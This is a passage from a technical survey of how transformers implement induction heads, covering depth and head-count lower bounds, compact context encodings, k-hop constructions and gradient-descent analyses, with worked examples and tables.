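is the same for every $y$. But if each $y_j$ has the sign of $w_j$, no term is negative and the sum is positive. Reversing every $y_j$ makes it negative. This is a contradiction, so $R$ must be at least $k+1$.

Under this assumption, a two-layer network of this type therefore needs at least $k$ heads in its first layer, and a network with one head per layer needs at least $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ layers. Both constructions match these lower bounds.

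How well the bound applies to real attention-only networks depends on how well its assumption holds for them. Rajaraman and colleagues support the assumption with a two-layer network they trained on sources of order 1. Averaged over 100 texts of 128 tokens, its first-layer attention went almost entirely to the previous token and varied little between texts. But the preprint reports that for higher orders, the only cases where the bound matters, the attention does depend somewhat on the tokens.

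The theorem also rules out only one way of computing the conditional $k$-gram, in which the score at a position is highest for texts where the contexts agree. A prediction depends instead on how the scores of different positions in the same text compare. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether the bound extends to the $k$-gram itself.

### Packing the context into one code

With feed-forward layers and layer normalization, the number of layers no longer has to grow with $k$. Rajaraman and colleagues had reason to expect this because three-layer networks with one head per layer learned sources of order 8 in their experiments.

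Their construction uses a single head to average the last $k$ tokens with unequal weights, so that the average encodes their order. The weight triples with each step back. For $k = 2$, the newer token gets 1/4 and the older one 3/4. With one-hot codes for A and B, the context A B (A first, then B) becomes $(3/4, 1/4)$, and B A becomes $(1/4, 3/4)$. Equal weights would give $(1/2, 1/2)$ for both.

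Softmax produces such weights if the score rises by $\ln 3$ with each step back and every position in the window also has a large number added to its score. As printed, the formula of Rajaraman and colleagues multiplies the whole score by a number that goes to infinity, which would put all the weight on the oldest token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* adds the large number instead, which produces the intended weights.

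Different contexts have different codes. Before division by the total weight, each coordinate is a sum of distinct powers of 3, so it is a base-3 number whose digits are all 0 or 1. The 1s in the coordinate for A mark the places where the context has an A. So a vector with one coordinate per symbol can encode a context of any length, if its numbers are precise enough.

Finding the positions with the same code is harder. The obvious score is the inner product of two codes, but it does not always favor identical ones. If the text ends in A B, the four possible contexts score as follows:

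| Earlier context | Code | Inner product with $(3/4, 1/4)$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | (3/4, 1/4) | 0.625 | 1 |
| B A | (1/4, 3/4) | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| A A | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.949 |
| B B | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.316 |

A A has the highest inner product, but it is the wrong context. In the 12-token example, A A occurs twice and B follows it both times. A sharp attention head with this score would therefore predict B with probability 1, when the correct probability is 2/3.

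The cosine is the inner product after both vectors have been scaled to length 1, and it picks out the right context. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$\langle a, b\rangle = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - b\rVert^2,$$

so the score is highest when the distance between them is zero. Scaling does not merge any codes either. The entries of every code add up to 1, so two codes that point in the same direction are identical.

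With two symbols and no normalization, the codes lie on the line segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. An inner product with a fixed vector is linear, so it is highest at an end of the segment. The ends are the contexts A A and B B, so a mixed context can never have the highest inner product on its own. Normalization moves the codes onto an arc of a circle, where each point has the highest inner product with itself. This nonlinear step is also the one that takes the network outside the attention-only bound, since its early attention weights still depend only on positions.

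Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Rajaraman and colleagues store a negative copy of each vector next to the original. This makes the mean zero, so the subtraction has no effect and the division rescales the vector to a fixed length.

### From three layers to two

The network must compare the code $u_n$ of the last $k$ tokens, including the current one, with the code $v_i$ of the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $i$. The code $v_i$ leaves out the token at $i$ because that token is the possible answer. In the three-layer network, the first layer computes $u$ at every position, the second computes $v$, and the third gives each position a score proportional to the cosine of $v_i$ and $u_n$.

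The first few positions need special treatment. Position 2 has only one token before it, and if that token is A, the position's code is $(1, 0)$, the same as for A A. Rajaraman and colleagues mark such positions with an extra coordinate. For $k = 2$, it equals 3 at position 2 and 7.5 at all later positions, and the third layer adds a bonus that grows with this coordinate.

Both codes come directly from the tokens, so *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) computes them in parallel, with two heads in the first layer, and matches them with one head in the second. This saves a layer but requires an extra head in the first. In one variant, the second layer normalizes its own queries and keys, and the network needs no feed-forward step between the layers. This variant leaves out the special coordinate, so up to $k$ false matches at the start of the text can distort the estimate. Their influence fades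 in a long text if the real context keeps recurring.

The main theorem of *What One Cannot, Two Can* also removes the second head. The remaining first-layer head computes $v_n$, and the feed-forward part reconstructs $u_n$ from it. This works because the two windows are almost the same. To turn the $k$ tokens before position $n$ into the last $k$ tokens, the network drops the oldest token, moves the others back one place and adds the current one.

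In the code, the oldest token is easy to find. Its weight is always more than 2/3, while all the others together have less than 1/3. If the network subtracts 1/2 from every coordinate of $v_n$ and replaces negative results with zero, only the oldest token's coordinate remains. Normalization then scales it to 1, which gives that token's one-hot code. Write $e(\sigma)$ for the one-hot code of a token and $C = 1 + 3 + \cdots + 3^{k-1}$ for the total weight. Then

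$$u_n = 3v_n + \frac{e(\sigma_n) - 3^k\, e(\sigma_{n-k})}{C}.$$

Multiplying by 3 moves every token one place back. The last term removes the oldest token, and the current token comes from the residual stream, which already contains its embedding.

Suppose $k = 2$ and the text ends in B A A. The two tokens before the last are B and A, so $v_n = (1/4, 3/4)$. Subtracting 1/2 leaves $(0, 1/4)$, which normalizes to $(0, 1)$, the code for B. With $C = 4$, the formula gives

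$$u_n = \left(\tfrac34, \tfrac94\right) + \left(\tfrac14, 0\right) - \left(0, \tfrac94\right) = (1, 0),$$

which is the code for A A, as it should be.

This reconstruction happens at a single position, so it doesn't need attention. The network has two layers, the fewest a small network can use for this task. Its matrices have the same dimensions for every $k$, but their entries depend on $k$, so a network built for $k = 2$ does not compute the 3-gram.

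### What the short networks pay for

The compact code gives near misses almost the same cosine as exact matches. For $k = 2$, the context A A had a cosine of 0.949 with A B, compared with 1 for an exact match. The gap shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, because the newest token has a weight of only $1/C$. A context of $k$ As and one that differs only in its newest token have a cosine of about $1 - 1/(2C^2)$.

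To give one match 99 percent of the weight when 999 other positions hold such near misses, the multiplier has to be 11.5 divided by the gap:

| $k$ | Weight of the newest token | Gap in cosine | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.051 | about 220 |
| 8 | 1/3,280 | 0.000000046 | about 250 million |
| 20 | 1/1,743,392,200 | about $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ | about $7 \times 10^{19}$ |

The cosine of the near miss falls short of 1 by roughly $2 \times 9^{-k}$, so representing the gap takes about $3.2k$ binary places. For $k = 20$, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round the cosine to 1. The network also needs about $\log_2 n$ more bits to keep the total error from $n$ positions below $1/n$. Together, these requirements give the precision of order $\log n + k$, which Rajaraman and colleagues say should suffice, though they do not work out a full error bound.

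The proof sketch of Rajaraman and colleagues uses powers of 2, which also give every context its own code. For $k = 20$, the gap would then be about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which 64-bit numbers can represent. But the oldest token would have barely more than half the total weight, so the threshold step in the two-layer network would have almost no margin. Either way, the precision must grow in proportion to $k$ when the width is fixed, because the code has to distinguish $S^k$ contexts.

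The table compares the five constructions. Its example uses 50 symbols and a context of eight tokens. The counts include the entries of the square matrices for attention and feed-forward steps, but not embeddings or position vectors.

| Construction | Heads in each layer | Width | Matrix entries, $S = 50$, $k = 8$ | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per context token | $k$, then 1 | $(k+2)S + k + 1$ | 7.0 million | $O(\log n)$ |
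| Doubling window | 1 in each of $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil + 1$ layers | at most $2k(S+1) + S$ | 11.0 million | $O(\log n)$ |
| Compact code, three layers | 1, 1, 1 | $6S + 3$ | 1.4 million | $O(\log n + k)$ |
| Compact code, two heads | 2, then 1 | $6S + 3$ | 1.0 million | $O(\log n + k)$ |
| Compact code, one head | 1, 1 | $6S + 3$ | 0.8 million | $O(\log n + k)$ |

The width of $6S + 3$ leaves out the negative copies for layer normalization, which double the width. The last two rows differ little because the one-head network replaces the missing head's three matrices with one more feed-forward matrix.

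At $k = 8$, the doubling network has fewer heads than the first construction but more weights, because its window must be a power of two, so it holds 16 tokens instead of nine. For long contexts, the doubling network is much smaller. With $k = 1{,}000$, it has about 87 billion matrix entries, compared with nearly 8 trillion for the network with 1,000 heads. The two-layer network with one head per layer would still have 0.8 million entries, but each number would need more than 3,000 bits.

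The compact code also works badly when a context has no exact match. The oldest token has the largest weight, so the closest alternative tends to share the oldest tokens and differ in the newest. After A B, the second-best context was A A, with a cosine of 0.949, while B B, which has the right newest token, came last with 0.316. When an n-gram model has no complete match, it normally keeps the most recent tokens instead. The problem grows with $k$ because the number of possible contexts soon exceeds the length of any text, so most of them have never occurred before.

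## Chains of lookups and the limits of more layers

Matching a longer context takes no extra layers if the numbers are precise enough, because the tokens to compare are at known distances. A chain of lookups is harder. If a text says that Lee works for Acme and, elsewhere, that Acme is based in Leeds, a network has to find "Acme" before it can look up Lee's city.

### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues define such chains by repeating the induction lookup. In a text $X_1, \ldots, X_N$, one hop from position $i$ leads to the position right after the most recent earlier copy of $X_i$, or to 0 if there is no earlier copy:

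$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\big(\{0\} \cup \{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}\big), \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big).$$

The $k$-hop task is to output the token at position $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$, or $\bot$ if the chain has reached 0. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary induction.

Their example is the text b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last token is an a, at position 12. The most recent earlier a is at position 6, so the first hop leads to the b at position 7. From there, the most recent earlier b is at position 4, so the second hop leads to the c at position 5, and the 2-hop answer is c. The b at position 9, which is followed by d, doesn't count because the second hop searches only the text before position 7. A third hop finds no earlier c, so the 3-hop answer is $\bot$.

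### Doubling the distance at each layer

Sanford and colleagues' construction follows a chain of $k$ lookups in about $\log_2 k$ layers, because every position does its own lookups at the same time and can pass on the results. Following the chain one lookup per layer would take about $k$ layers.

The first two layers do induction, as before, except that each position also records where its hop led. In the third layer, each position attends to the place it recorded and copies the record it finds there, which leads two hops back. In the fourth layer it does this again with the new records, which makes four hops. The table follows the chain from the e at position 11 in the same text:

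| Position | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | e | b | e |
| Record after layer 2 (1 hop) | none | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Record after layer 3 (2 hops) | none | none | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Record after layer 4 (4 hops) | none | none | none | none | 2 |

In the fourth layer, position 11 reads the record at position 8, which already leads two hops further, to position 2. The 4-hop answer is therefore a.

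The theorem gives the number of layers for $k$ hops as $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$, where the brackets mean rounding down, so 1,024 hops take 12 layers. Each layer has one head, the embedding dimension is fixed, and the precision is $O(\log N)$ bits.

The printed proof has an error when $k$ isn't a power of two, and the construction needs one more layer in these cases. According to the proof, three layers are enough for three hops, but in this construction no position has computed more than two hops by then. A network can avoid the extra layer if its first head attends to the latest earlier copy of the current token, instead of the previous token, and never to its own position. Adding 1 to the copy's position gives the destination of the first hop, which is then available after one layer instead of two. After two layers, each position stores the token one hop away and the position two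 hops away, so the third layer can fetch the token three hops away.

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on the task. The models had two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters, and the texts had 100 tokens from a four-symbol alphabet. Each model had to handle every $k$ from 0 to 16. Four layers worked well up to 4 hops, five up to 8, and six up to 16, which is consistent with each added layer doubling the reach. The attention patterns closely matched intermediate steps of the chain, so the trained models seem to use a similar method.

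### A lower bound that rests on a conjecture

To argue that the depth must grow with $\log k$, Sanford and colleagues compare transformers with a standard model of distributed computing. In this model, many machines split an input, each with only enough memory for a small part of it, and exchange messages in rounds. These machines can simulate each layer of a transformer of limited width in a constant number of rounds.

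In the "one-versus-two cycle" problem, the machines in this model receive the edges of a graph in no particular order and must determine whether it is a single cycle on $N$ nodes or two separate cycles on $N/2$ nodes each. According to the conjecture of the same name, this takes at least on the order of $\log N$ rounds. Computer scientists widely assume the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

A $k$-hop network can solve the cycle problem. To encode the edge between nodes 2 and 3, write

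$$p \;\; 2 \;\; q \;\; 3 \;\; 2 \;\; q \;\; 3 \;\; p \;\; \_$$

where $p$, $q$ and the blank are extra symbols. If a 2 comes later in the text, the first hop leads to the second $q$ and the next hop leads to the 3 after the first $q$. If a 3 comes later, two hops go through $p$ and lead to the 2. Two hops therefore take one step along an edge, in either direction.

For $k = 6$, the graph is either a hexagon or two triangles. Six hops from node 1 make three steps along the edges, which lead back to node 1 on a triangle but to the opposite node on a hexagon. Hops only go left, but the next edge may be written further right, so the text repeats the whole list of edges $k/2$ times, which makes it about $4.5k^2$ tokens long.

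If a transformer solved the $k$-hop task with far fewer than $\log k$ layers, simulating it would solve the cycle problem in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows. The formal result covers chains whose length $k$ grows as a fixed power of $N$, up to about $\sqrt N$, and networks in which the number of heads times the dimension is at most of order $k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. It gives no minimum depth for a fixed number of hops, such as two.

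Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or a width of at least order $N/k^6$. A recurrent network reads from left to right while the chain runs from right to left, so it can't use doubling. A similar bound applies to a single attention layer that writes out intermediate tokens before it answers. Either it writes at least $k$ of them, or the product of its number of heads, dimension and precision is at least of order $N/k^6$.

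### One layer with few heads

Some limits on chains hold at any dimension and precision for a single attention layer with a linear read-out. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) prove one such limit in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, for a task they call endpoint selection. The input consists of a pair of tokens, plus a selector and a fixed query token. The layer must output the first token of the pair if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2.

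Selecting a token by its position is a special case of 2-hop. If we rewrite the input "a b 2 #" as "1 a 2 b # 2 #", the first hop leads from the last # to the selector 2, and the second hop leads from 2 to b.

One head cannot do endpoint selection if both "a b" and "b a" can occur. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye extend this to longer chains by proving that $k$ heads cannot solve the $(k+1)$-hop task. Their proof is short for $k = 1$. It uses two bits, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and these four texts:

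| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Text | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The answer is the parity of the bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The tokens at positions 2 and 4 depend only on $x_0$, the token at position 6 depends only on $x_1$, and the other tokens are fixed.

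The layer chooses between 0 and 1 by the difference of their scores. With one head, this difference is a sum over positions divided by a positive total weight. The total weight doesn't affect the sign, so only the sum matters, and each of its terms depends on at most one bit. It therefore has the form

$$F(x_0, x_1) = c + g(x_0) + h(x_1),$$

and for any such function

$$F(0,0) - F(0,1) - F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0,$$

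because every $c$, $g$ and $h$ cancels. To answer correctly, the layer needs $F(0,0)$ and $F(1,1)$ to be at least zero and $F(0,1)$ and $F(1,0)$ to be negative. The left side would then be positive, so no choice of weights works.

The $k$ heads have $k$ different denominators, and clearing them produces products of $k$ factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so each product is independent of at least one of the $k+1$ bits. The terms for the two values of that bit cancel in the alternating sum. A text with $k+1$ hops can encode the parity of $k+1$ bits because each hop can combine one more bit with the running result.

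For a single lookup ($k = 0$), the theorem implies only that the layer needs at least one head, so it does not rule out 1-hop induction. A different encoding gives a slightly stronger result from the same argument. Two of the texts from the INDEX proof are "? $x$ 0 $\bar x$ ?" and "0 $x$ ? $\bar x$ ?", where $\bar x$ is the opposite of the bit $x$. The answer is $x$ in the first and $\bar x$ in the second, so it is the parity of $x$ and a bit that records the position of the earlier question mark. Every position again depends on at most one bit, so a single head with a linear read-out fails.

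A 1-hop text cannot encode a third bit in this way. Once we fix the bit that decides where the last earlier question mark is, the answer is a single token and depends on at most one other bit. The parity argument therefore does not rule out 1-hop induction with two heads. The earlier counting argument gives a stronger bound for long texts, requiring at least 23 heads at 1,023 tokens. In longer chains, giving the first hop two possible places also adds one bit, so $k$ hops need at least $k+1$ heads rather than $k$. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye note that the known constructions use a number of heads exponential in the number of hops, which leaves a large gap between the lower bound and the constructions.

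Endpoint selection needs only two heads, with five dimensions and $O(\log n)$ bits for $n$ possible tokens. In Tesfaye and colleagues' construction, one head gives more weight to the first token of the pair and the other gives more to the second. Each selector gets less attention in the head that favors the token it selects, which leaves more of that head's weight for the pair. With selector 2, the second token gets a total weight of about 0.75 across both heads and the first gets about 0.69. A single head can't do this, because changing its denominator scales both tokens' scores equally.

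Training gave a similar result. When every ordered pair could occur, two-head models reached 100 percent accuracy, while the best one-head models reached 65 to 72 percent. A one-head model can't answer all four texts for a pair correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 75 percent.

However, Tesfaye and colleagues found that one head followed by a small feed-forward network did about as well as two heads alone, with a similar number of parameters. So these head counts, like the earlier minimum of 23, apply only with a linear read-out.

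### Why Alice and Bob are not enough for two layers

Bhattamishra and colleagues show why the kind of communication argument behind the one-layer bound does not give an unconditional limit on deeper networks, even those with two layers. In their version of the one-layer argument, Alice and Bob exchange $3m(p + \log N)H$ bits for $H$ heads, width $m$ and precision $p$, no matter how they divide the text.

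A small two-layer transformer can solve a problem that would require two parties to exchange a long message. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half of an $N$-bit text and want to know whether their halves are identical. They need to exchange at least $N/2$ bits. A two-layer transformer can make the same comparison with only two heads per layer and $O(\log N)$ width and precision. In the first layer, each position in Bob's half attends to the corresponding position in Alice's half and records whether the bits differ. The second layer averages these records and checks whether the average is above zero.

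For example, if Alice holds 1011 and Bob holds 1001, the records are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the halves differ. The first layer has combined Alice's bits with Bob's, much as a previous-token head combines each token with the one before it. The same network works for any other equal division of the text if the positions are renumbered.

A protocol that covers all two-layer transformers must therefore use at least on the order of $N/(\log N)^2$ bits per unit of $mpH$. Alice can always send her whole half, so no task on $N$ bits needs more than about $N$ bits of communication. Dividing this maximum by the bits per unit shows that the best lower bound on $mpH$ this method could give for two layers is of order $(\log N)^2$, so it can't show that the size must grow as a power of $N$.

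### An unconditional bound for any fixed depth

Chen and colleagues get around this obstacle by using more than two players and a task designed for the causal mask. For example, a text might list many facts about each company, then each person's employer, then one person's name, and finally the kind of fact wanted, such as "director". The answer is the director of that person's employer.

In general, there are $L$ tables $z_1, \ldots, z_L$, a starting value $i_0$ and a query $w_1, \ldots, w_{L-1}$, and the network must compute

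$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \ldots, \quad i_L = z_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1}).$$

The table that the network needs last comes first in the text, and the query comes at the end.

Doubling would work if the choice of fact didn't depend on the query. The entry for Lee's employer could then attend to earlier positions and copy the one fact about Acme before the query about Lee appears. But the entry comes before the word "director", so the causal mask prevents it from using that word to choose a fact. It would have to copy every fact about Acme, and they don't fit in a short vector. The last position can instead follow the chain one step per layer, which takes $L+1$ layers, including one to read the starting value.

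Chen and colleagues prove that $L$ layers are not enough for a small network. With $H$ heads of dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision, a network with a causal mask fails whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With a fixed number of layers $L$, the size must therefore grow as a power of $n$, but with $L+1$ layers it only needs to grow as a power of $\log n$.

In the proof, each player holds one table or the query, and each layer is one round of messages. Players with later parts of the text can question players with earlier parts and keep the replies. The earlier players forget the questions after each round, because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. The earlier tables are much larger than the later ones, so no player can simply send its table.

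The proof then finds, round by round, a large set of tables that all lead to the same messages. After $L$ rounds, the player who must answer cannot distinguish many versions of the last table $z_L$. The player can be right in every case only if these versions agree on every entry that the query might look up, and Chen and colleagues show that there are too many versions for that.

The exponent is so small that the theorem is purely asymptotic. For two layers it is $1/256$, and a million raised to that power is about 1.06. Ruling out even a two-layer network with $Hdp = 2$ would require a text of $2^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{77}$.

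The result also depends on the causal mask. Without it, every position can attend to the query, so doubling works again and $O(\log L)$ layers are enough. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar size bound for transformers without a mask would settle long-standing open problems about Boolean circuits.

### Proved and conjectured separations

| Claim about depth | Status |
|---|---|
| One layer needs size proportional to $n$ for induction, while two need about $\log n$ | Proved |
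| With a causal mask, $L$ layers need size polynomial in $n$ to compose $L$ functions, while $L+1$ need only polylogarithmic size | Proved for each fixed $L$, but informative only for astronomically long texts |
| Networks of limited width need on the order of $\log k$ layers for $k$ hops | Depends on the one-versus-two cycle conjecture, and only for $k$ growing as a power of $N$ |

None of these theorems shows that a small network needs a third layer for two hops. The conjecture-based bound requires $k$ to grow with the length of the text, and the composition task is harder than 2-hop because of its query. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye pose another open problem of finding a specific function of $n$ bits that a few attention-only layers can compute with a polynomial number of heads but one layer can compute only with exponentially many.

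## Whether training finds the constructed weights

All the constructions use hand-set weights, and training may not find the same ones. At many points while training their simplified two-layer network, Bietti and colleagues tested whether each matrix had stored the pairs that the construction requires.

### Measuring what a matrix has stored

Bietti and colleagues measure recall for each of the three memories, $M_1$ (previous position), $M_2$ (token match) and $M_3$ (output). Recall is the share of intended pairs for which the memory, given one vector, scores its partner highest. If $M_3$ should store 65 pairs and retrieves the right output for 52 of them, its recall is 0.8.

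Recall does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. Dividing $M_1$ and $M_2$ by a thousand leaves their recall unchanged but makes attention almost uniform, so a network can have perfect recall and still predict badly. Bietti and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy too. They counted only predictions from a trigger's second occurrence onward, because the token after it is random the first time.

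By this count, ordinary two-layer transformers reached the accuracies of 95 percent or more given earlier. The one-layer models reached 55 percent, far above the 1.5 percent expected from guessing among 65 characters. They may have used character counts, since a trigger's successor follows every occurrence of the trigger and is therefore often unusually common in the text.

### The output matrix learns first

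To find the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the predictable successors and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. Training $M_1$ and $M_2$ did not help while $M_3$ was still random. $M_3$ learned the right pairs when trained alone, but accuracy stayed low until $M_1$ and $M_2$ were trained too. $M_2$ was easier to learn with $M_1$ frozen than $M_1$ was with $M_2$ frozen, but training them together seemed to help both.

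The matrices thus learn in roughly the reverse of the order the network uses them. If $M_3$ is random, attending to the right token doesn't make the right prediction more likely, so the gradient gives the attention matrices no useful direction. $M_3$ can learn before the attention matrices do because, with uniform attention, the second layer returns an average of the whole text, which always includes the answer.

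One difference between the trained and constructed matrices was that $M_1$ learned the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. Bietti and colleagues say this is because the first-layer head only has to record each trigger's first appearance. If a character has an independent 5 percent chance of appearing at each position, it first appears after position 64 in only about 4 percent of texts.

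The other difference appeared when they trained the feed-forward layer too. The network quickly learned the bigram statistics, and the recall of $M_3$ also rose early, but in-context predictions improved only slightly until the attention matrices were learned too. Later in training, $M_3$ and the bigram matrix both moved slightly from their constructed forms, as they would if the bigram matrix had begun to use the induction head's output.

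Induction also took longer to learn when triggers were fewer or rarer, apparently because there were then fewer examples for training $M_3$. Varying the triggers between sequences slowed learning too, probably because $M_2$ then had to store more pairs.

### Induction in three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also prove, for an idealized version of their network, that one gradient step on each matrix is enough if the steps come in the order $M_3$, $M_2$, $M_1$. The proof relies on a formula for what a single step stores. Suppose a matrix $W$ starts at zero and has to predict one of $N$ equally common answers $y$ from an input vector $x$. With step size $\eta$, the first step gives

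$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} U_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=k] - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)^\top.$$

The step pairs each output vector $U_k$ with the difference between the average input when the answer is $k$ and the average input overall, so parts of the input that don't depend on the answer cancel.

For $M_3$, the input is an average of the whole text. The text always contains a B when the answer is B, but only by chance otherwise, so the step pairs B's output vector with the second layer's copy of B. It also stores an unwanted pair, because the first layer still averages over earlier tokens and leaves traces of B at every later position. If the B is halfway through a long text, the unwanted pair is about 0.69 times as strong as the correct one.

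The step on $M_2$ uses these traces. Take a text of ten tokens with the trigger A at positions 4 and 10 and B at position 5. At position 5, the first layer's average is one fifth A, while the mean of this share across all ten positions is about 0.12. $M_3$ already makes attention to B useful, so the step pairs the query for A with the trace of A, which is unusually strong at B's position.

The second layer now attends to every position that contains a trace of A. The prediction improves if position 5 has more of that trace, which happens if its first-layer head attends to position 4. The step on $M_1$ therefore pairs position 5 with position 4. Averaged over many texts, it pairs each position $t$ with $t-1$, with a strength proportional to

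$$\frac{1}{t}\,\Pr(\text{the trigger first appears at } t-1).$$

Both factors can be small for late positions, which would make those slow to learn.

The theorem makes many simplifications. It assumes infinite data and enough dimensions to treat different vectors as perpendicular. Each text has one trigger, which occurs exactly twice, and the loss counts only the prediction after the second occurrence. The proof fixes the order of the steps and assumes the network still predicts at random before each one. For $M_2$, it restricts the keys to the first layer's output, and for $M_1$, it replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation.

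It also needs a vocabulary size $N$ that is very large compared with the text length $T$. In the step on $M_2$, the right pairs have strength of order $1/T$, while the bound on the errors is of order $T/N$, so the right pairs are guaranteed to stand out only if $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. The experiments used texts of 256 characters, for which $T^2$ is 65,536, but a vocabulary of only 65 characters. Bietti and colleagues describe part of this bound as crude, and their network learned even though $N$ was far outside the range the bound covers.

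### Theorems that start with the first layer

Other proofs train the layers in the opposite order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives such a proof for random first-order Markov chains. In its reduced network, the first-layer head has one trainable score for each distance to an earlier token, and the second layer has one trainable number that sets how sharply it matches. A text with positions 0 to 1,000 therefore needs 1,002 trainable numbers.

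Gradient descent first adjusts the distance scores and then, with those frozen, the sharpness. This can work because in a first-order chain, no earlier token is more informative about the current token than the one just before it. The theorem says that for suitable learning rates and numbers of steps, the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log(T+1)}{(T+1)^{c\gamma}},$$

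where $T+1$ is the length of the text, $\gamma$ is a positive constant and $c$ does not depend on $\gamma$ or the size of the alphabet. The trained network also approaches the conditional 1-gram as texts get longer.

In the rest of the network, the values and the output map are fixed, and the feed-forward part is assumed to return the correct code even while the first layer is wrong. This assumption is mild for a first-order chain, because the code is the current token, which the residual stream already holds.

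This result builds on two papers from 2024. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, by Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, analyses a linear attention-only network without softmax, according to *What One Cannot, Two Can*. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, by Nichani, Damian and Lee, uses a "disentangled" transformer, which keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates, much like the one-hot construction. Both analyses start from favorable initial weights.

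Wang and colleagues study a different task, in which the tokens are random numbers. The network must output both the number that appears two places before the last and a softmax average like the one in their definition of induction. Their two-layer network has only six trainable parameters. They first train the first layer's distance penalty, which grows without limit, so the copy of the previous token becomes exact. Then they train the other five parameters.

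| Work | Data | Network | What the proof fixes or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Random tokens with one repeated pair | Two layers with random vectors | One step per matrix, from the output back to the first layer |
| Edelman and colleagues | First-order Markov chains | Two linear attention layers, no softmax | Favorable starting weights |
| Nichani, Damian and Lee | Causal graphs, including first-order chains | Two layers with separate coordinates | Favorable starting weights, two training stages |
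| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | First-order Markov chains | Two softmax layers | Only distance scores and sharpness change, in that order |
| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian random numbers | Two layers, six parameters | First layer trained to the end before the second |

These proofs use opposite training orders, so neither order is necessary for gradient descent to reach an induction head. The analyses that start with the first layer either fix the output map or make it a single number, so there are no output pairs to learn first.

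### Why the induction head appears suddenly

The network of Wang and colleagues learns to copy by position almost immediately, while its induction part plateaus before improving abruptly. One reason is that the induction score depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. Both start at a small value $\sigma$, and the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially. A weight that grows from 0.01 to 0.49 takes about as long to reach 0.07 as it does to get from there to 0.49. For most of that time, the loss barely changes. The position score doesn't depend on such a product, so it can grow at once.

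The length of the plateau is of order

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L \,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^2},$$

where $L$ is the length of the text, $\alpha$ is the importance of the positional part relative to the induction part, and $w$ is the final value of the query and key weights. Doubling the text roughly doubles the wait, and so does starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

The factor of $L$ comes partly from the task. In the main illustration, $w$ is 0.49, so when the current number is 1, an earlier 2 gets only about 1.6 times the weight of an earlier 0. The target is then close to a plain average of many random numbers, which mostly cancel in long texts and leave little to learn from. In Muşat and colleagues' 2025 three-parameter model, the time grew with the square of the context length instead.

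### Longer contexts with few heads

Edelman and colleagues reported that single-head models did no better than bigram models on higher-order Markov chains. Nichani, Damian and Lee used $k$ heads, in both their theory and their experiments, for the corresponding task with $k$ parents per token. This suggested that a two-layer network needs one head for each token of context.

Rajaraman and colleagues trained networks with one head per layer for longer and found that two layers learned chains up to order 4, and three layers learned chains up to order 8, the highest they tried. They averaged the test loss over three runs for each order. The earlier failures were therefore not caused by a limit on what one head per layer can represent, and may have been caused by too little training.

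The two-layer construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* later explained the two-layer result, and there is some evidence that training produces something similar. For order 3, the constructed first-layer head gives weights of about 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69 to the tokens one, two and three steps back. In a trained two-layer network, the weights also rose from one to three steps back and were zero for tokens further back.

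The compact code needs that pattern, but an attention map cannot confirm that the feed-forward layer reconstructs the second code as the proof does. There is no full gradient-descent theorem for these higher orders. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives only a perturbative analysis, and only for the version with two heads in the first layer.

### Competition from memorized pairs

In ordinary text, a network can often predict the next token without induction because the same pair of tokens occurs throughout the training data. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculate how much this slows the learning of the induction head. Unlike the staged proofs, their analysis lets the attention and output weights change together.

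Their data has a symmetry that makes this possible. Common tokens come in partner pairs, such as "Alan" and "Turing", and swapping one pair with another everywhere leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. The average gradient therefore cannot favor one pair over another. If the weights start as a combination of certain simple operations, such as "attend one position back" or "output the partner of this token", gradient descent keeps them in that form.

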